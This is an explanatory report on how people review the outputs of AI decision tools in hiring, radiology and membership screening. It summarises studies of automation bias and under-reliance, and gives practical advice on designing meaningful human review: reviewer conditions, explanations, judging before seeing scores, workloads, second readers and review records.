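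Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who contradicted stereotypes, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs. The order of the tasks significantly affected how differently people treated the two kinds of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. These results justify studying the test further, but an employer could not rely on it to protect against a biased tool.

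Participants in this experiment could follow the AI without accepting a bad candidate, because the four serious candidates were about equally good. Using the recommendation to break a tie was not unreasonable, and one severely biased set was too little to reveal a pattern. The experiment shows that people who judge a few files at a time can pass on a system's bias almost in full. It is much weaker evidence of how many outright mistakes they would catch. Suppose the invented association's tool slightly favoured graduates of certain universities among borderline applicants. An officer could defend every decision she made while the refusals as a whole were still skewed against other applicants.

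### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how people handle outright mistakes. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers.

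He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told them how accurate their system was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications so they could learn when to trust it. The results below are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters. They cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

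| Help received | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but they did not open significantly more of the applicants' information. When decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.52). The group with the 75% system did better only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that better AI makes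 people spend less time checking, but only weak evidence that worse AI leads to better decisions.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention with a small model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, checking an application costs her C, and checking always reveals the right answer. Let P be the probability she gives to the candidate being good after she has seen the AI's output. She checks only if

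C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C.

Suppose checking an AI's assessment is a tenth as bad for a recruiter as making a mistake, so C is 0.1. If the AI leaves her 80% sure that a candidate is good, she would be wrong a fifth of the time without checking, so she checks and gets it right. If a more accurate AI leaves her 95% sure, the 5% risk of a mistake is too small to justify checking. She accepts the result, and one in twenty of these decisions is wrong. The more accurate AI leads to more errors, even though she acts sensibly given how much a mistake matters to her. With a perfect AI the errors disappear again, so the accuracy of the recruiter and the AI together first falls and then rises as the AI improves. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, who investigates less when her subordinate is well informed, is in much the same position.

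The model assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right, and the trial contradicts this. Recruiters with the 85% system were right in about 74% of cases, so they would have done much better by accepting everything it recommended. They must have changed at least 12% of its right answers into wrong ones, however many of its mistakes they caught. Even the recruiters who knew that their system was right more than 99% of the time rejected its advice in about 15% of cases. Accepting recommendations without checking them therefore explains only part of these results.

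The 75% system raised the accuracy of recruiters with long experience in human resources by 3.1 points and that of less experienced recruiters by 0.4. The near-perfect system raised accuracy by 10.9 points for the experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the less experienced. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which helped when the advice was poor and hurt when it was excellent.

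### What earlier experiments found

*Disparate Interactions*, a 2019 paper by Ben Green, the critic of oversight policies, and Yiling Chen, had already reported both problems. Green and Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The scores also widened the gap between their predictions for Black and White defendants.

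In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help if people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt if the AI was better.

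Dell'Acqua's figures fit this pattern. His recruiters were right 72% of the time without help, so pairing them with a system that was right 85% of the time wasted much of its accuracy. With the 75% system, only slightly better than they were, the pair did about as well as the AI alone. The average from the 106 experiments is therefore a poor guide to any particular organisation. Each organisation needs to know how its own reviewers compare with its tool.

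Research from 2025 and 2026 adds an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues measured how much of a system's bias reaches the final choice. It also adds records of professionals who have worked with AI for years, though researchers rarely know the right answer in every real case.

### Hiring managers who skip the review

Hiring managers don't have to look at every file, as people in experiments usually do, and the manager who only glanced at the red candidates was not unusual. The ICO frequently saw evidence in its talks with British employers that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. The employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

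According to the ICO, employers used the tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs. Assessments for these jobs are hard to review because the reviewer has little time for each person, and a graduate's short CV gives her few facts to check the score against.

The ICO gathered this evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 through what it describes as voluntary engagement rather than an audit or investigation. The findings are good evidence that managers skip reviews, but the ICO looked only at how the employers ran their processes, so the findings don't show how many suitable candidates lost out.

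Survey estimates of how often employers automate the rejection of job applicants vary. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder survey that put the share of companies rejecting applicants without human review at 21%. Both surveys come from commercial firms, and the figures may not measure the same thing.

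### Radiologists who were right nine times in ten

The evidence from radiology appears much more encouraging. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* argues that experienced people add most value in the rare cases where they disagree with a machine. Its main evidence is that radiologists "overrode" an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans and were right nearly nine times in ten.

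Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, studied 32,501 scans from an 18-month period and published their results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, RT Magazine reports. Doctors had ordered the scans to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Aidoc's software flagged suspected clots to help radiologists decide which scans to read first. The radiologists and the software agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Specialists in chest imaging reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them.

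The study counted disagreements, most of which were not overrides in the ordinary sense. DOTmed reports that the specialists sided with the radiologist in 89.8% of cases where only the radiologist had found a clot, and in 85.6% of cases where only the software had. The case numbers can be roughly reconstructed from these percentages and the 483 confirmed clots that only radiologists found.

| Result | Scans (approximate) | Specialists sided with the radiologist |
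| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 538 | 483 |
| Only the software found a clot | 177 | 151 |
| Radiologist and software agreed | 31,786 | Not part of this review |

In about three-quarters of the disagreements, the software had raised no alert and the radiologist found a clot by reading the scan. This takes skill, and it shows why hospitals should still have radiologists read scans that get no alert. But it does not require the radiologist to reject an alert. Radiologists did that in only about 177 cases, or roughly one scan in 180.

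Reviewers can be right in nine overrides out of ten and still miss most of the tool's errors. Suppose the association's officers override 100 of the tool's results and are right in 90 of those cases. If the tool made 800 errors, the officers caught about 11% of them and 710 remain. The Northwell study cannot be used to calculate a catch rate because it does not count the clots that both the radiologist and the software missed. Its figure of 99.2% for the share of clots that radiologists detected fits its other numbers only if every scan on which the radiologist and the software agreed is counted as correct. The same assumption gives a wrong reversal rate of about 0.25%.

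The nine-in-ten figure is a little uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covers a presentation of the same study, reports that the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements, about twice the 11.3% in the later accounts.

Other hospitals have had different results. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI tool with the radiologists' original reports on 3,316 patients. The radiologists missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23, and the radiologists also raised more false alarms. If they had overruled the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would usually have been wrong.

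The best case for combining human and AI assessments comes from *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three medical centres. The AI alone made 43 errors, of which 36 were false alarms. Radiologists alone made 29 errors, of which 17 were missed clots. Radiologists working with the AI made 7 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues would expect a gain here, since the radiologists and the AI had different weaknesses, so each could correct the other, and the radiologists were more accurate to begin with.

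### When reviewers stop disagreeing

Most of these studies average their results over time, so they cannot show whether reviewers' behaviour changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a large academic hospital system for about five years after it introduced AI for detecting lung clots. The data cover 62,915 scans read with the tool. Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of its alerts at first and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

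The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned how reliable the alerts were, or that they stopped examining them critically. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because they had no independent diagnoses to check against. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring. But only about one scan in ten showed a clot, so a modest decline in accuracy might not noticeably change overall mortality.

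Even after five years, some of the radiologists rejected half of the alerts while others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so a moderate amount agreed with 91% of alerts, compared with 81% both for those who did so rarely and for those who did so most. Presumably the rare users were ignoring the tool and the most frequent users were scrutinising it, so the same rate of disagreement can reflect very different levels of care.

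### Why reviewers follow wrong advice

Researchers offer several explanations for over-reliance, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

*Anchoring* means that a number or label pulls a person's judgement towards it, even when they have reason to disregard it. In the résumé experiment, the best sign of anchoring is that some participants followed recommendations they considered poor, although the advice was also a convenient way to choose between equal candidates. Medicine offers better evidence because its tasks have right answers. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when influenced by AI. People also anchor without AI, as recruiters in the Monash trial did on an applicant's first answer.

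*Low expected error* makes checking seem pointless. This cause has the best support because Dell'Acqua randomly varied the AI's accuracy and measured the time people then spent. An officer at the association who reads 40 files a day would meet about three errors a day if the tool is wrong in 8% of cases, but fewer than one if it is wrong in 2%. At the lower rate, she would spend most days confirming correct results. The falling rejection rate among radiologists is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

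There is little evidence on the effect of time pressure. The ICO saw managers neglect low-scoring applicants when there were many applications, but those managers differed from others in many ways besides their workload. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes, so their experiment did not test the effect of more time. In the hospital data, radiologists rejected 18.5% of alerts on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had an hour for 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each, but those with the 85% system spent only 19 seconds on each, so a shortage of time cannot explain why they checked so little. Time surely matters when a manager has thousands of files, but reviewers who are given more of it may not use it.

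*Fear of blame* is a plausible reason for over-reliance because an override leaves a record. An officer who admits someone the tool would have refused has to explain herself if the new member turns out to be incompetent, but if she confirms a wrong refusal, she can blame the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that worries about liability may have encouraged radiologists to agree with alerts, but they did not test this. The participants in the résumé experiment followed the AI even though they had no employer to fear, so over-reliance can occur without fear of blame, though that fear could make it worse.

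*A lack of independent information* leaves reviewers with little basis for disagreeing with the AI. In the résumé experiment, the candidates' qualifications gave participants almost no reason to prefer one over another. Radiologists can look at the whole scan, and in the hospital data they had nearly always opened it before the alert arrived. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two groups. However, the groups were in separate studies and had very different training, and none of the studies varied how much independent evidence the same reviewers had.

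### Why reviewers reject good advice

People also give AI less weight than it deserves, which some researchers call "automation neglect". Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in which 227 radiologists examining chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight. There are signs of this in practice too. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports on a breast-screening trial with nearly 55,000 women, in which radiologists were up to three times as likely to trust another person's opinion as the AI's, even though the AI detected more cancers than radiologists did.

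One likely cause is that reviewers cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. If an officer knows that the tool makes mistakes but not where, she may pick out results that look odd, many of which will be right. Confidence in her own judgement makes this worse. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters gained less from near-perfect advice than the others, and recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before gained even less.

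Distrust can be useful if it leads to a proper check. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who underestimates the AI makes fewer mistakes, because she checks more often and checking always works. Real reviewers can check and still be wrong, so the benefit depends on how good they are. General advice to be sceptical of AI is therefore a risky remedy for over-reliance, because it may lead officers to override more often without getting better at choosing which results to override.

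An office, or even one person, can both over-rely and under-rely on an AI tool. An officer might accept 380 of the tool's 400 wrong refusals because they look routine and, swayed by good writing, admit 50 people it had rightly refused. Her overall rate of agreement with the tool could still be over 98%, which would not reveal either problem.

### How far the experiments apply to professionals

Wilson and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave them $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Few had much experience of hiring. A careless choice would not lose anyone a job, and participants would never have to work with the person they chose. The researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Some participants in the remaining trials were probably not trying very hard either.

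Professionals do not necessarily do better. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the résumé experiment, although that analysis was exploratory. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals who had money at stake and believed they were working for a real client, yet they handled both good and bad advice poorly. The British managers had real vacancies to fill, but many seem to have barely looked at the low scorers.

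Experiments may make people more careful than they are at work. A participant sees a few dozen files at most and knows that somebody is studying her answers, whereas an officer at the association reads 10,000 files a year and hardly anyone looks at how she decided. A 25-minute task also can't show whether, over several years, reviewers become better at spotting a system's faults or stop looking for them.

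Dell'Acqua's task was also artificial because recruiters judged mathematical ability from a short profile, without calling a referee or speaking to the applicant. This removed most of the advantages a person might have over the system, so his results probably apply less well to reviewers who gather their own facts.

The field studies have the opposite weakness. The radiologists had real patients, but nobody knew the right answer for every scan or randomly varied the AI's accuracy. Medicine may also be an unusually favourable setting for human review, because a clot is either there or not, specialists can settle most disputes, and a later scan may expose a mistake. By contrast, when the association refuses an applicant, she usually disappears from its records, so the officer may never find out that the refusal was wrong.

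The direction of the effects is therefore more trustworthy than their size. A biased tool will probably pull the association's officers in its direction, and they will probably check less as it becomes more accurate. But no study here measured membership officers at work, so the 90% figure from the résumé experiment can't predict how often they would follow the tool, nor can the radiologists' record of nine in ten predict how often the officers' overrides would be right.

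## Setting up a review that can change the outcome

The same officer may correct the tool's mistakes or simply approve them, depending on the job the association gives her. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet to reduce its risks. She needs *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the result. She also needs *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge to notice a problem and know what would fix it. The third condition is *self-control*, so that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which is difficult if she is exhausted or bored. The fourth is *fitting intentions*, which means that she wants to do the job properly.

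Oversight fails if any of these is missing. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a racist overseeing a university's admission system could have all the power and knowledge he needs and use them to reject highly ranked applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the result. An officer who lacks one of them is therefore not to blame for a wrong refusal. Overseers seem to sense this. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

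The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) builds on the same conditions and collects practical measures for meeting them. It replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override a decision when appropriate. Agency is very close to causal power and leaves out tiredness and attention, so the table below keeps self-control.

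| Condition | What the association has to provide | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to act | The officer can change a result before the letter goes out, without asking permission | The software lets her add a comment but not alter the result |
| Access to information | She can open the whole application and knows the criteria and the tool's weak points | She sees a name and a score |
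| Self-control | She has a workload she can read properly, with breaks and some variety | She has to clear 40 files in a morning |
| Fitting intentions | Her manager judges her by how sound her decisions are | Her manager counts closed cases |

A review can meet the conditions on paper and still fail in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. The software let advisers override the algorithm. But the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

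### Who reviews

A reviewer needs to know the criteria well enough to recognise a mistake in applying them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts. The comparison rests on a few tables, but it suggests that any temporary staff the association hired to review files would probably spot a wrong date of birth and miss a misread qualification.

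Expertise helps reviewers see errors, but it is unclear how well it protects them from AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that more experienced pathologists depended less on AI advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that the bias they measured affected experts as much as novices. Experts may also reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people assessing tutors' work, novices accepted more wrong suggestions than experts but were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.

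The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no evidence of automation bias, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. That is encouraging for the association's officers, but four studies can't establish how officers would behave after reviewing many files.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. This may be a reason to choose sceptical reviewers, but the researchers measured these attitudes rather than changing them, so the experiment doesn't show whether making an officer more sceptical would have the same effect.

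Even a good reviewer can have other duties that interfere with the review. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also check the selection for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Similarly, an officer with a target for new membership fees should not check admissions.

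Training should include practice on the system's actual failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, and it recommends teaching operators how to respond to the most common failures. Airports do something similar while screeners work, using software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows them whether they found the threats.

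Feedback is probably an important part of training. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, and it made no difference to how they handled the next seven. This was not a training course, but it suggests that merely seeing errors does little. Sterz and colleagues also note that training has had inconsistent benefits across studies. The association could give each officer a day with old applications, some the tool got wrong and some it got right, and tell her the answer after each one. She needs to see both kinds because an officer who practises only on errors may learn to override everything.

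### What the reviewer sees

The officer needs the application, the supporting documents, the criteria and a way to contact the applicant. An explanation from the tool only provides information about the score. Experiments have often found that such explanations make it harder for people to catch mistakes, although many designers expect them to help.

The best test for an organisation that judges proposals is Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). In this field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations, which were real entries to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve, according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators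 with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Written reasons made people comply more but did not improve their decisions further.

The AI also rejected some entries that experts rated highly. One of the speakers in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* explains that evaluators who saw only the recommendation were quite willing to overrule it in those cases, but those who also read the reasons followed it too often. This is worrying for the association because a fluent explanation of why an applicant falls short could make the tool's 400 wrong refusals harder to catch.

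Other experiments also suggest that explanations can lead people to accept wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* found that written reasoning made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to reject incorrect ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an earlier experiment in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no observable gain overall. The kind of explanation may matter too. In a pilot study of lending, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features had influenced the recommendation, and 70.9% when they saw a prediction of what would happen to the loan. Participants varied so much that a larger study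 might not find the same gap.

An explanation can help if it makes a mistake easy to see. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with AI advice. When the explanation highlighted where the AI's route went through a wall, people relied less on wrong advice. Only 31 people took part in that comparison, and few errors in an application are as obvious as a line through a wall, but the principle is still useful. An officer has nothing to check if the tool writes "Professional experience appears insufficient", but if it writes "Two years of practice found on page 4, three required", she can turn to that page, where she may find a second employer that the tool overlooked.

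The association could also leave out the recommendation and show only evidence. Benk and Miller studied 290 participants, giving some recommendations and others a design that helped them test their own hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of errors they made. If the association compared only overall accuracy, it could miss that a new interface had replaced wrong admissions with wrong refusals.

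The EDPS recommends showing how reliable an output is, but there is little evidence that confidence displays help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on over-reliance, found no significant difference between telling people when the AI was unsure and showing them an ordinary explanation. If the tool's confidence matches how often it is right, the association would probably gain more by using that confidence to decide which files an officer reads.

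### Before or after the score

An officer can form her own view before she sees the tool's. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a device that interrupts people's habits to make them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these functions to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

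*To Trust or to Think* tested three such devices. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table shows the results for picking the ingredient.

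| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system seemed (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing devices reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did far better on the meals where it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so by a rough calculation, people with a device must have done about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over a simple delay.

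People also found the forcing devices more complex to use than immediate advice. Satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a design, because people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. If an association asked its officers which screen they preferred, it might well choose the one that helped them catch the fewest errors.

Judging first has another advantage, which is that it leaves a record of what the officer thought before the tool influenced her. Researchers use such records to calculate the *weight of advice*:

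w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is her final answer. If a grant assessor gives a proposal 60 points, the tool gives it 80 and she settles on 70, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely.

Two independent and equally good estimates deserve equal weight, so giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own, and they generally became more accurate. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted wrong advice. Having reviewers judge first therefore shows when they have deferred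 to the AI, but doesn't prevent them from doing so.

The time added depends on the method. A 30-second delay on each of 40 files adds 20 minutes a day. Judging first means the officer has to read the whole file, which uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. That approach makes most sense for refusals and grant proposals, where the association wants a real second opinion anyway.

### Forty files and four hours

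Time limits can make over-reliance more damaging. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images in their study. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors, though they did not accept wrong advice more often.

Suppose the association has one reviewer with four hours for the day's 40 applications. That gives her 6 minutes a case. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, she can properly read only 12 cases a day, or 30% of them.

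She might try to check all 40 anyway. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for mistakes the AI was likely to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to check, which is a good reason not to let reviewers choose what they check.

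The association could have her read refusals first, the cases nearest the cut-off, or a random share. She reads 3,000 files a year. The table shows how many of the tool's 800 errors would be in those files, and so how many she could catch. As before, a wrong refusal costs €3,000 and a wrong admission €500, and 300 of the errors are among the 1,000 files nearest the cut-off. Half of those 300 are wrong refusals. The other 500 errors are spread evenly over the remaining files.

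| Files she reads | Wrong refusals among them | Wrong admissions among them | Cost of those errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals first | 300 | 0 | €900,000 |
| Nearest the cut-off | About 205 | About 205 | About €720,000 |
| Random share | 120 | 120 | €420,000 |

A reviewer will see the most errors if she starts with cases near the cut-off. But if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong admission, starting with refusals will show her the errors that do the most harm overall.

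Each method misses some errors. A reviewer who reads only refusals never finds a wrong admission, and one who reads files near the cut-off misses qualified applicants with very low scores. Reading a random share finds the fewest errors, but it is the only method that fairly estimates how often the tool is wrong across all files. The EDPS warns that errors affecting people outside a sample may go unnoticed, and it recommends more scrutiny of risky or low-confidence cases. A reasonable compromise would be to read 10 refusals and 2 random files a day.

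Skimming all 40 files could still work if it caught enough errors. Reading refusals first covers 300 errors and skimming covers all 800, so a skim would have to catch errors at three-eighths the rate of a proper reading to correct the same number. If a proper reading catches half the errors it covers, a skim must catch about 19%. But skimming also puts 9,200 correct results at risk of being wrongly reversed, compared with 2,700 when refusals are read first. The association can test both methods on old files before it chooses.

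The tool refuses 16 applicants a day, and reading all of their files properly takes 5 hours and 20 minutes. That is 80 minutes more than staff now have. Without the extra time, four refusals a day go unread, and the association must either delay them or accept the legal consequences of letting software alone decide them.

### The cost of disagreeing

If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of writing, a busy officer will agree more often. Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this by requiring half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, but this gap disappeared once the researchers took other differences into account.

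Making overrides take extra effort therefore discourages good ones as well as bad ones, so an association that did this to prevent careless overrides would also lose corrections that applicants need. It is better to require a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. At a minute a case, this takes her 12 minutes a day, which is more than half the time needed for a proper reading. That is a lot of time, but without a reason, there is no evidence that she thought about a case before agreeing.

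Overriding the tool takes effort, and reviewers may also fear being blamed for it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after an override could deter reviewers. Managers should therefore treat an honest mistake the same way whether the officer agreed with the tool or overruled it. If an override leads to a telephone call or a longer check, that time should not count against the officer's daily quota.

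Reviewers also respond to what they think their employer wants. The EDPS describes a Joint Research Centre study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019, management rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

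Paying reviewers for accuracy is less promising than it sounds. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants the chance of a bonus, which made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75 for the top tenth, so a larger one might work. But Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that found motivating people to oversee AI can become more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. One likely reason is that a careful reviewer of a very good system rarely finds an error, so her results look much like a careless reviewer's.

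### When to use a second reader

The EDPS describes two ways of having a second reader check a decision. In a sequential review, the second reader sees the first reader's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. A parallel review protects better against anchoring, because the second reader can anchor only on the tool's score, which the association can also hide.

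Suppose each reader catches half of the tool's errors, readers miss errors independently, and they settle every disagreement correctly. Two readers working in parallel then catch 75% of the errors in the files they read. But each file takes 40 minutes of staff time, so in four hours they finish 6 files instead of 12. If those 12 files contained four errors, one reader would catch two of them. Two readers would, on average, see two of the errors and catch 1.5. When staff hours are fixed, a second reader therefore lowers the total number of corrections.

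That makes a second reader worthwhile mainly where one mistake is very serious, as in an expulsion, or where the first reader is unsure. The 300 grant proposals also suit a second reader, because assessors can reasonably differ and there are few enough to read twice. The association should send the second reader some agreements with the AI system as well as overrides, because checking only overrides would make disagreeing slower and open to more scrutiny than agreeing.

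Two readers can also make each other less careful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, applied a template for documenting oversight to a hiring system with two designated overseers. This exposed a risk of diffuse responsibility, since each overseer could assume that the other had checked. The association can reduce this risk by naming one person who decides and writing down what the other should examine.

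### Recording why a reviewer agreed

Many organisations record overrides and little else. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion site, Thokozile Phiri asks whether an organisation could show six months later what the reviewer saw, the system's confidence level, which version produced the recommendation, what else the reviewer knew and whether the reviewer could still intervene. Royce Priem replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so the software has to capture them then. These are users' views, not official guidance, but the list is a sensible basis for a form for recording reviews.

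The example below is a refusal in which the officer agreed with the tool, since agreements are usually where the record is thinnest.

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions | Tool 3.2, criteria of March 2026 | Software |
| What the officer opened | Form, two certificates, one reference; 19 minutes | Software |
| Her first judgement | Refuse, unsure; entered before the score appeared | Officer |
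| What the tool showed | Refuse, 58 points, cut-off 62; "two years of practice, page 4" | Software |
| Could the result still change? | Yes, no letter sent | Software |
| Best evidence against the decision | The reference mentions earlier work abroad | Officer |
| Final decision and reason | Refuse. The employer abroad confirmed by telephone that the work was unsupervised, and the criteria require three supervised years | Officer |
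| Matters to pass on | The form has no space for work abroad | Officer |

The most useful field on the review form is probably the one for evidence against the decision. An officer has to look through the file to name the strongest point in the applicant's favour, whereas she can write "I agree with the assessment" without opening it. If a language model drafts these entries, they are no longer evidence that she looked.

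The last field lets an officer report a fault that she can't fix herself. Sterz and colleagues think that an overseer of university admissions may have enough power if she can ignore the system's output and forward problems to the provider. If she couldn't forward them, she would have to correct the same mistake on every similar application.

### Signs of a nominal review

Some signs of a nominal review are visible without reading the files. The reviewer may decide in seconds, have no access to the documents, or give the same reasons in every case. She may need a manager's permission to overrule the tool but not to agree with it, or nobody may remember what happened after the last override. NL Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) summarises the Dutch data protection authority's guidelines, whose questions about people, technology, design, process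 and governance are meant to help organisations ensure that human intervention is not merely symbolic.

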